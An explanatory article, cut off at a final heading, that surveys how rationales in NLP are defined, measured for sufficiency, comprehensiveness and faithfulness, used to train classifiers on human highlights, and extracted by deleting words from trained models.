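# Rationales in NLP: testing whether a model relies on the same evidence as people

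## What a rationale is and what it can tell us

In natural language processing (NLP), a rationale is a part of a text that supports a decision about that text. When someone calls a film review negative and points to the words "the plot drags", those words are the rationale. People can mark rationales by hand, and researchers have developed methods to extract them from models. Comparing the two is a way to test whether a model relies on the evidence that a person would use.

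Most of this work concerns text classification, which means giving a text one label from a fixed set. For example, a classifier might label a review as positive or negative, a comment as containing a personal attack or not, or a passage as supporting or refuting a claim. It learns the task from examples that are already correctly labeled. Software first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses these to compute a probability for every possible label. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a model gives a review 0.92 for "negative" and 0.08 for "positive", it predicts "negative" with confidence 0.92, though the prediction may still be wrong.

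A model's prediction does not show which words of the input led to it. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gave an early and influential definition of a rationale as a short, coherent subset of the input's words that is enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the whole text. Its example is a beer review with separate star ratings for look and smell. The rationale for the five stars for look is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The sentence about caramel aromas is not part of that rationale, but it would be the obvious one for the smell rating. A rationale therefore belongs to a particular decision, and one text can have several.

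A human rationale is the set of words a person marked as evidence for a label. A model rationale is the set of words that a method, or the model itself, identifies as evidence for the model's prediction. Some methods score how important each token is to a trained classifier, for instance by deleting the token and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes, and keep the highest-scoring tokens. Other methods build the selection into the model, so that one component picks words and a second predicts from those words alone.

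The word "rationale" also has a looser use. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) traces the word in NLP to a 2007 project that trained a film-review classifier on words people had highlighted, and applies it both to extracted words and to new sentences that justify a prediction. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) calls the first kind highlights and the second free-text explanations. One of its examples has the label "contradiction" because one sentence says a race dog runs on the track and the other says the dog runs around his yard. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". Neither sentence contains this fact, so a highlight, which can only pick out words from the two sentences, could not state it.

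Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers can't delete a free-text explanation from the input to see whether the prediction changes, because it was never in the input. A free-text explanation usually can't replace the input either. In an example from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" explains the answer "have fun" to a multiple-choice question. A model that sees only this sentence, and not the question, faces a different task. Using "rationale" for extracted words and "explanation" for written sentences avoids confusing the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" to "rationale" because, they argue, "rationalization" implies that the words were selected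 with a human intent, which the model may not have.

### Sufficient, comprehensive, compact

It is easy to pick a subset of words from a text, but most subsets are useless as evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) sets out three conditions that a good rationale should meet, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still uses them.

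A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the full text does. It is comprehensive if the words left over no longer contain enough information to predict the label. It is compact if it is short and made up of connected stretches of text. Without the compactness condition, the whole text would always qualify as a rationale, because it meets the other two conditions trivially. Models that select their evidence before predicting enforce compactness with a limit or penalty.

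Comprehensiveness is the least obvious of the three. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate it with a one-sentence review whose writer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste further words on it. The words "extraordinarily horrendous" are sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because a reader who never saw them could still guess the label from the complaint about wasting words.

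In this form the conditions describe how much information the words carry. Whether a given trained model depends on them is a separate matter, and DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that supply rationales, measure it with two subtractions:

Sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

Comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the rationale

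All three confidences are for the label the model predicted from the full text, even if it would choose another label for the shortened text. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale is sufficient, because the model loses little confidence when the other words are removed. A high comprehensiveness score means that the model depended on the rationale.

In this invented example of the arithmetic, a classifier reads the review "We saw it on Friday, and the plot drags and the acting is dreadful" and predicts "negative" with confidence 0.92. The table gives the results for four candidate rationales.

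| Candidate rationale | Confidence on these words alone | Confidence without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drags", "dreadful" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| "dreadful" | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "We saw it on Friday" | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| the whole sentence | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The pair "drags" and "dreadful" does well on both sufficiency (0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02) and comprehensiveness (0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37). Without both words, the classifier is close to chance. "Dreadful" alone is nearly as sufficient, but deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence by only 0.08 because "drags" still supports the prediction. A low comprehensiveness score is therefore ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the word or may have had other evidence for the same prediction. Sufficiency helps separate these cases. "We saw it on Friday" also scores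 low on comprehensiveness, but the classifier can only guess when given that phrase alone. The phrase's comprehensiveness score of −0.01 means that the classifier became slightly more confident without it, which suggests that the phrase was not the reason for the prediction. The whole sentence has the best scores of all but doesn't show which words mattered, so a rationale must also be compact.

Some papers reverse the direction of sufficiency. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) counts negative differences as zero and subtracts the result from 1, so that a higher number is better. On this scale "drags" and "dreadful" score 0.98 for sufficiency instead of 0.02, although the classifier behaves the same way. For comprehensiveness, a higher number is better in both versions.

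Both scores also share a weakness, because removing words can turn the text into an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on whole sentences has had no practice with fragments like "drags dreadful". Sun lists this among the limits of deletion tests, along with the loss of useful context. Some of the lost confidence may come from the strangeness of the text rather than from the missing evidence.

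### Does it match people, and did the model use it?

Researchers judge a model rationale by its plausibility and its faithfulness. A plausible rationale matches the words that people mark, or at least convinces people who look at it. Researchers measure this by overlap with human rationales. A faithful rationale accurately reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, which researchers try to measure with sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

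Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with one that reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be worse than one that looks like nonsense, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

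Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had played no part in any prediction. Because every explanation simplifies, they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high enough for one task or kind of input and too low for another.

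In measurements too, evidence that does well on one of the two properties can do poorly on the other. Sun compared three forms of extracted evidence (single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases) on two reasoning tasks with two language models. Pairs of phrases did best on most properties and agreed closely with human annotations, but they had low comprehensiveness. Single tokens scored highly on comprehensiveness.

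Testing whether a model relies on the same evidence as people requires answering both questions. Suppose a person marks "drags" and "dreadful" in the invented review, and an extraction method returns the same two words for a different classifier. Suppose also that deleting both words leaves this classifier's confidence at 0.91, while deleting "Friday" cuts it to 0.50, perhaps because most of the reviews mentioning Fridays in its training data were negative. The match is then no evidence about what the classifier relies on. A method that returned "Friday" would have scored zero on agreement with the person, but it would have correctly identified a word the classifier relies on. Deletion alone can show that "Friday" matters to the classifier, but only comparison with the person's marks shows that a person would not judge the film by that word.

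### Why anyone wants human-like evidence

The most obvious reason to check what evidence a model relies on is to catch shortcuts, patterns that happen to go with a label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews after adding a shortcut to about 0.3% of the training reviews. They inserted one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then swapped these names into the test reviews. The name from the negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the name from the positive reviews cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the name matched the label, accuracy rose to 97% on positive reviews and 87% on negative ones, so a test set with the same pattern as the training data would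 have made the flawed classifier look excellent.

Checking which evidence a model relies on can reveal problems that its accuracy hides. In an example from image recognition, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan's *Explanation Alignment* describes a model trained to recognise handwritten digits in pictures where the colour of a small square in the corner revealed the digit. The model scored 99.6% on test pictures with the same colour cue and 46.1% when the colours were random. The researchers could see the problem without the second set of pictures, because the spot that mattered most to the model lay on the digit in only 4.8% of cases, against 69.9% for a model trained with random colours.

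The training data alone can't show what a model relies on, so each model has to be tested. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) stress in *UNMASK* that this does not establish that a classifier trained on those pairs uses the word. They had a language model edit suspicious patterns out of the texts while keeping the meaning, and recorded how the predictions changed. After training on the same data, the classifier BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and the closely related RoBERTa on six.

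The other reason is justified trust. Jacovi and Goldberg write that people might use a highlight to dispute a decision ("the model wrongly ignored this sentence"), to find out whether an error came from reading the wrong passage or misjudging the right one, or to decide how far to follow the model's advice. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, goes further and calls for AI systems that reason as their users do, so that people are "both willing and justified to rely" on them. The paper's survey found that many users consider such similarity essential when an AI's reasons matter to them. Plausible rationales alone can make people willing to rely on a system, but whether they are justified in doing so depends on the rationales being faithful.

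Still, a mismatch with people need not be a fault in the model. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that instructions usually encourage annotators to mark short and sufficient highlights but not complete ones, so a model may rely on good words that the annotator saw no need to mark. People are also poor judges of the evidence on some tasks. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott and colleagues (2011) asked three people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written for pay. On 160 reviews, two of the three did not do significantly better than chance. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports human accuracy on these data of 57% for positive reviews and 61% for negative ones, and automated classifiers were more accurate on both. A classifier that used only the words people find suspicious would lose much of that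 advantage.

A valid cue, unlike a shortcut, still works on texts from other sources. Accuracy on more reviews from the same source cannot separate the two, because an actor's name would predict the labels there as well as a real sign of deception would. Even the fake-review cues might be habits of the particular people who were paid to write the fakes.

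## Movie reviews: training a classifier on the words people highlighted

A developer who worries that a classifier will learn shortcuts can show it during training which words should count. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced this idea and the term "rationale" to NLP in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted to reduce labeling work. A label applies to a whole review, so a training algorithm needs many labeled reviews to work out which of the thousands of words in them were responsible for the labels. A person who has just read and labeled a review already knows roughly which words mattered and can highlight them.

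The experiment used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected from the Internet Movie Database. Pang and Lee had kept only reviews with a clearly high or low rating, though most of them mix praise, criticism and plot. The test set was 200 of these reviews. In the other 1,800, one of the experiment's three researchers highlighted the phrases that supported the known label, about 8.5 per review, so the main results depend on one person's judgment of what counts as evidence.

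Under the guidelines, annotators had to highlight "the most important words and phrases" that would persuade someone to see the film, or to avoid it if the review was negative. They had to mark enough to support the label convincingly, but they did not have to mark everything, and they could skim a plot summary even if that meant missing a phrase. The highlights are therefore a sample of the evidence in each review.

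To measure how much people agree, two of the researchers and two paid students annotated 150 of the reviews. When they chose labels themselves, each matched the original labels 92% to 97% of the time. The number of phrases they highlighted varied much more, from 5 per review for one annotator to 11 for another. Zaidan and colleagues counted a phrase as shared if another person's highlight overlapped it at all. By this lenient measure, the annotator who highlighted the most had marked 80% of the phrases chosen by the one who highlighted the least, but the reverse figure was only 40%. In four cases, two people used the same passage to support opposite labels, including "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

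Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators. The fourth, a student, took about 4.5 times as long. Most of the work in labeling is reading, and annotators find the evidence as they read, so labeling and highlighting a review together was faster than doing them separately.

### Contrast examples

The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard tool for sorting texts at the time. It ignores word order and assigns a weight to each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. A review's score is the sum of the weights of the words it contains, apart from a constant and an adjustment for length, and a score above zero means "positive". Training finds small weights that, as far as possible, give every positive review at least +1 and every negative review at most −1, with a penalty for each review that misses its target.

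Zaidan and colleagues added a requirement for each highlighted phrase. They copied the review, deleted that one phrase, and called the result a contrast example. A reader who has lost a good piece of evidence should be less sure of the label, so the classifier should be less sure too:

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here x is the full review, v is the contrast example and w is the list of weights, so w·x and w·v are the two scores. The label y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin μ is how far the contrast example's score must move toward the other label, though the example can keep its original label. The term ξ is zero when the score moves by at least μ and grows with any shortfall, which is penalized.

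The invented review from the previous section, "We saw it on Friday, and the plot drags and the acting is dreadful", shows the effect. Suppose an annotator highlighted "drags" and "dreadful", and the margin is 0.5. Classifier A has weights of −1.5 for "Friday" and −0.1 for "dreadful". Classifier B has weights of −0.7 for "drags" and −0.9 for "dreadful". All other weights are zero.

| Text | Score from A | Score from B |
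|---|---|---|
| Full review | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Without "drags" | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Without "dreadful" | −1.5 | −0.7 |

Both classifiers score the review below −1, so they are equally good if judged by the label alone. But removing the highlighted words changes A's score by only 0 and 0.1, which violates both new constraints, while it changes B's score by 0.7 and 0.9. The penalties therefore steer training toward B and away from the coincidence about Fridays.

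The left side of the formula is similar to the later comprehensiveness measure, but uses SVM scores instead of confidence. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, also trace ERASER's sufficiency measure back to contrast examples. In 2007, however, deletion was used to train classifiers and not yet to explain them.

Deletion is also simpler in a linear classifier than in later models. Subtracting the shortened review's score from the original's cancels out everything except the deleted phrase, so the constraint has almost the same effect as adding that phrase to the training set as a tiny review. Removing a word always changes the score by that word's weight, whatever other evidence remains, so "drags" cannot mask the effect of "dreadful". Broken sentences don't affect the SVM because it ignores word order. Zaidan and colleagues warned that this would change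 with richer features, and suggested replacing the words with a neutral marker.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, noted that contrast examples don't obviously extend to photographs, because any color used to replace a highlighted region is itself a feature. They instead built a statistical model of how each annotator chooses highlights and trained it together with the classifier. With only 100 training reviews, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for each of four annotators with different habits. In early experiments that gave the highlights full weight, the system became better at predicting highlights but noticeably worse at classifying reviews.

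### What the highlights added

With 1,600 training reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. That removed about a third of the errors, although on a test set of 200 it amounts to some seven reviews. Most of the gain remained when only half the training reviews had highlights:

| Training reviews | No highlights | Half highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
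| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Doubling the number of plain reviews from 800 to 1,600 gained 1.6 points, while highlighting 400 of the first 800 gained 2.3. If highlighting doubles the time per review, highlighting those 400 took about half as much extra work as labeling 800 more. Zaidan and colleagues did not establish that the advantage of highlighting over extra reviews was statistically significant.

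They also trained ordinary SVMs on parts of reviews and tested them on whole reviews. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training texts reduced accuracy significantly, so the annotator had found much of the useful evidence. Training on only the highlighted phrases reduced accuracy even more. The unmarked text therefore also contained evidence that the classifier could use, some of it probably in phrases that the annotator had skipped, as the guidelines allowed. Part of this loss may instead have come from training on fragments and testing on whole reviews. The experiment also can't show whether the unmarked evidence was valid, because a shortcut learned from the training reviews would have worked on the test reviews too.

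Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, ran a similar comparison on cancer pathology reports, training a classifier to identify where in the body each cancer began. Specialists had highlighted the evidence, about 14 words or 4% of a typical report. The basic model reached 88.5% accuracy when trained on whole reports, 88.1% when trained on reports without the highlights, and 80.1% when trained on the highlights alone, so the highlighted words added little to overall accuracy. They mattered a little more for rare cancers, since a score that counts all 69 sites equally fell from 0.567 to 0.553 without them.

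Metzner and colleagues also tested whether highlights help more than extra documents, at a much larger scale than in 2007. To 87,252 training reports they added either 96,679 highlights, each as a short training text of its own, or the same number of additional reports. The highlights raised the basic model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, and the additional reports raised it to 90.3%. A more elaborate model went from 90.0% to 90.4% with the highlights and 90.8% with the reports. When accuracy is the goal, they recommend labeling more reports. The comparison doesn't account for labeling time, and a specialist who is already reading a report can probably highlight a phrase faster than label another report. But adding only 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites generally lowered overall performance.

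### Do highlights make neural models more accurate?

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, were the first to train a neural text classifier on human rationales. Their network learned to estimate how likely each sentence was to contain a highlight, then gave likelier sentences more weight when classifying the review. On the 2007 film reviews it reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a similar network that learned the sentence weights from the labels alone. Adding contrast examples raised the accuracy of their own version of the 2007 SVM from 86.4% to 88.9%.

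Later models start with much more knowledge of language. BERT and its relatives have already trained on large amounts of general text before they see a single film review, so highlights may have less to teach them. The usual way to use highlights here is attention regularisation. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each token when it processes the others. Training then minimises a sum:

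total loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between attention and highlights

The number λ sets how much the highlights count. At test time the model gets the text without highlights.

Kamp and colleagues applied this method to four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and the detection of arguments. Average scores over three runs improved on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. For BERT, 83% of these improvements were consistent across runs, but for GPT-Neo none were. Sufficiency did not identify the highlights worth training on, although the researchers had expected words that suffice for a prediction to teach a model most. Metzner and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from discarding the least sufficient highlights.

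A model that improves when trained to attend to the words people highlighted has not necessarily learned anything from the annotator. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a control that earlier work lacked. The researchers trained some models to direct attention to the highlights and others to direct it to the same number of randomly chosen tokens, avoiding highlighted ones where possible. With 500 training reviews from the 2007 film review dataset, BERT had a macro F1 of 0.74 without this guidance (1 is perfect, and the score is close to accuracy when the labels are balanced). Across five ways of measuring the mismatch between the model's attention and the chosen tokens, scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 with human highlights and from 0.80 to 0.92 with random tokens. With all 1,472 training reviews and no guidance, BERT scored 0.92 and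 the newer model DeBERTa scored 0.96.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that models could fit the training set only by memorising it. The unregularised models began to memorise it after about 70 to 100 training steps. Models regularised with human highlights or random tokens did not, and both kinds learned in much the same way.

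### Texts from other sources

Highlights could still help a model cope with distribution shift, where the texts it is used on differ from those it was trained on, because valid cues, unlike shortcuts, carry over to the new texts. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on 1,200 of the 2007 reviews and tested them on other kinds of text. The table shows accuracy for the SVM with and without contrast examples, and for BERT trained on labels alone and as a select-then-predict model. In the select-then-predict model, one component learns from the highlights to pick words, and another predicts from those words only.

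| Test texts | SVM, labels only | SVM, contrast examples | BERT, labels only | BERT, select-then-predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 75.2% | 79.1% | 85.9% | 90.4% |
| Amazon product reviews | 50.9% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 92.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 55.7% | 74.8% | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Tweets | 49.8% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 68.6% |

Both classifiers gained much more on Amazon reviews than on film reviews. The SVM also gained much more on Yelp reviews, but BERT gained only about as much there as on film reviews. The SVM figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Katakkar and colleagues fixed the SVM's settings in advance instead of tuning them, and without highlights it performed close to chance on Amazon reviews and tweets. BERT's gains are more convincing, although the select-then-predict version did slightly worse than ordinary BERT on tweets. Training BERT to predict both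 the label and the highlighted words gave smaller gains, and highlighting a quarter of the training reviews was enough to achieve them.

The same methods did not help with natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, scored 86.5 on one set of sentence pairs from other sources when it trained on labels alone, and 81.9 and 77.1 with the two neural methods. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because annotators had highlighted 80% of the vocabulary of the sentence pairs at least once, compared with 21% for the film reviews. Highlights can teach a model which words matter only if the same words matter across texts. "Amazing" is evidence for a positive review almost anywhere, but hardly any word is evidence for a contradiction in general.

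The benefit under distribution shift also depends on the model. Kamp and colleagues found that attention regularisation raised BERT's score on argument detection by 14% for topics missing from its training data, against 1% for familiar topics. The other three models did not improve on the unfamiliar topics.

### Does the evidence become more human?

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) compared Zhang and colleagues' network, which was trained on highlights, with the version that learned its sentence weights from labels alone. For each of 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the three sentences that each network had weighted most heavily and judged which set better supported the label. They preferred the sentences from the network trained on highlights for 43% of the reviews and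 those from the other network for 20%, and rated the two sets as equal for 36%. The network without highlights tended to pick sentences about the plot. The network trained on highlights was also slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

These judgments measure plausibility, so a network trained to find sentences like those people highlight can be expected to produce sentences that people like. In a small set of reviews that both networks got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the network trained on highlights tended to pick sentences supporting its wrong label, while the other more often picked sentences supporting the right one.

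Testing directly whether the model's use of words has changed requires an importance score that training did not target. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a BERT-like model on short film-review snippets and pushed the attention in its last layer toward the human rationales. They then measured token importance in several other ways. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Input × gradient multiplies each token's input values by the output's sensitivity to them. ALTI and DecompX trace each token's contribution through the network. The first five rows of the table show agreement with people as the percent chance that a randomly chosen rationale token scores higher in importance than a randomly chosen other token, so guessing would give 50. The last two rows show macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

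| Measure | No rationales | Last-layer attention trained to match | Attention rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| Classification, snippets | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Classification, 2007 film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

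Training on the last layer's attention made that attention match people's highlights far more closely but left most of the other measures about the same. The network could meet the training goal in its last layer while its earlier layers processed the text much as before. It still became somewhat better at classifying the 2007 reviews. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that relying on more human-like evidence had made the model more robust, but the other measures give little support for that.

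The last column comes from a stricter experiment, in which Ferreira and colleagues required the mismatch with the human rationales to stay very low. They measured the mismatch with attention rollout, which makes this limit harder to meet by changing a single layer. All five measures then moved toward the human rationales, but classification got worse on both the snippets and the film reviews. This fits the 2007 result that a classifier loses accuracy when it learns from the highlighted phrases alone.

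Herrewijnen and colleagues also found that human highlights left importance scores unchanged, this time using SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the tokens. For BERT trained on all the film reviews, agreement between SHAP and the highlights was 0.61 without regularisation and 0.58 to 0.62 with it.

Yet their most revealing experiment did find a change in behavior. They planted a shortcut in 500 training reviews by changing the punctuation in up to three quarters of them, so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. With the shortcut in three quarters of the reviews, BERT scored 0.55 on ordinary reviews. Regularisation with human highlights raised this to between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the measure of mismatch. Random tokens gave 0.43 to 0.77, and did worse than the highlights under four of the five measures. But BERT still relied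 on the shortcut. When the researchers swapped the punctuation so that it pointed to the wrong label, BERT scored practically zero with or without highlights. DeBERTa did better with highlights under one measure, scoring 0.37 against 0.20 with random tokens and 0.05 without regularisation, but its results varied widely between runs.

SHAP showed almost none of this change in what BERT relied on. With the shortcut in three quarters of the reviews, SHAP's agreement with the human highlights stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 when BERT was regularised with those highlights, compared with 0.54 without regularisation. Either the change was too subtle for SHAP to detect, or agreement with human highlights is a poor way to look for it.

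## Deleting words from a trained model to find its evidence

A developer who already has a trained model can look for its evidence by deleting words and watching what happens to the prediction. Leave-one-out importance does this one word at a time:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here x is the full text, x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, and f(y | x) is the model's confidence in y, the label it predicted from the full text. The result is the comprehensiveness score of a rationale that contains only word i.

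It therefore has the same weakness when evidence repeats. In the invented review of the film seen on Friday, "dreadful" has an importance of only 0.08 because "drags" remains. In a long review that makes the same complaint five times, leave-one-out may give every word a score near zero.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a variant that measures the model's loss on the correct label, which may differ from the label it predicted. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label, so it is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as P shrinks:

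importance = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its reported scores follow this version. Li and colleagues applied it to three neural networks that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Deleting an obvious sentiment word had a larger effect on the more accurate networks. The average importance of "wonderful" was 0.7 in the least accurate network, which classified 45.3% of sentences correctly, and 9.5 in the most accurate, which classified 52.6% correctly.

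Some words had negative importance, which means that the network did better without them. The sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" is correctly labeled negative. Erasing "revelatory" gave a score of −0.90, meaning that the loss fell by 90%. If the network had originally given the correct label a probability of 0.10, erasing the word would raise that probability to 0.79. Erasing "bonehead" helped with "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and erasing "enjoying" helped with a reviewer who kept thinking "i should be enjoying this". In each case the network had responded to a word's usual sentiment and missed how the rest of the sentence changed it. A person would not mark "revelatory" as evidence for a negative review, but it helps explain the network's mistake.

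### The fewest words that flip the decision

To find evidence spread over several words, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label:

minimize |D| subject to label(e − D) ≠ label(e)

Here e is the text, D is the set of deleted words and |D| is their number. A text of 120 words has more than 10³⁶ subsets, too many to check. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to choose the deletions by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. It decides whether to keep or delete each word, while the classifier under study stays fixed. The reward is 1/|D| if the label changes and zero if it doesn't, so changing the label with two deletions gives a reward of 0.5, and with ten, 0.1. A penalty for switching between keeping and deleting within a sentence encourages the model to remove whole phrases.

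Li and colleagues tried this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which have separate ratings from 1 to 5 for value, rooms, service and location, to see whether a classifier could tell these aspects apart. Since a good hotel tends to be good at everything, they kept the 50,000 reviews for each aspect in which its rating differed most from the others. In the sample reviews they present, the deleted words were mostly opinions about the right aspect. A network with a memory component needed fewer deletions than a simpler recurrent network, for which the search sometimes deleted passages about other aspects.

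Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, and it was also more accurate. But the evidence is weak, because it consists of a few example reviews with no measure of agreement with people. Both classifiers were also often wrong, and the simpler network chose the correct room rating, out of five, only 29.8% of the time. A small change in confidence can also change the label if 3 and 4 stars were almost tied before any words were deleted.

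### Input reduction

A flipping set contains words that the model can't do without. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, worked from the other end and asked how much they could delete before the prediction changed. Their method, input reduction, has four steps:

1. Record the model's prediction on the full input.
2. Calculate the importance of every remaining word.
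3. Delete the least important word.
4. If the prediction is still the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Exact leave-one-out scores would require running the model separately for every word in every round. Feng and colleagues estimated them from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes. Computing it takes a single pass through the model and back. In their experiments, the estimate picked the same words for deletion as the exact calculation. They also used beam search to follow up to five promising orders of deletion at once, which produced shorter results.

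Feng and colleagues tested three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a stretch of a paragraph. In SNLI, a natural language inference task, it labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In VQA, it answers questions about pictures. The researchers deleted words only from the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact.

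One SQuAD paragraph reports that the Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State, while the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practiced. The model gives two confidences, one for where the answer starts in the paragraph and one for where it ends. Its answer was "Stanford University" at every step:

| Question after each deletion | Confidence (start, end) | Next word to go |
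|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | none |

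The search deleted "Broncos" first, although it is the only word that distinguishes the two teams and a person can't answer the question without it. The model's confidence stayed near 0.9 until the search deleted "Where", and its answer didn't change even then.

Deleting words reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" and raised the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced inputs averaged only 2.27 words on SQuAD, 2.30 on VQA and 1.50 on SNLI, often with little loss of confidence.

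To test whether the remaining words meant anything to people, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. The workers also saw each original input with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred. The SQuAD accuracies below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers.

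| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The model gives the right answer on all of these reduced inputs, because the search never accepts a deletion that changes the answer. People lost most of their accuracy on SQuAD and on entailment pairs. They had little or no preference for the model's chosen words over random ones, except on the picture questions. Their accuracy on neutral pairs barely fell, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when most of a sentence is missing.

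### Why the surviving words can be meaningless

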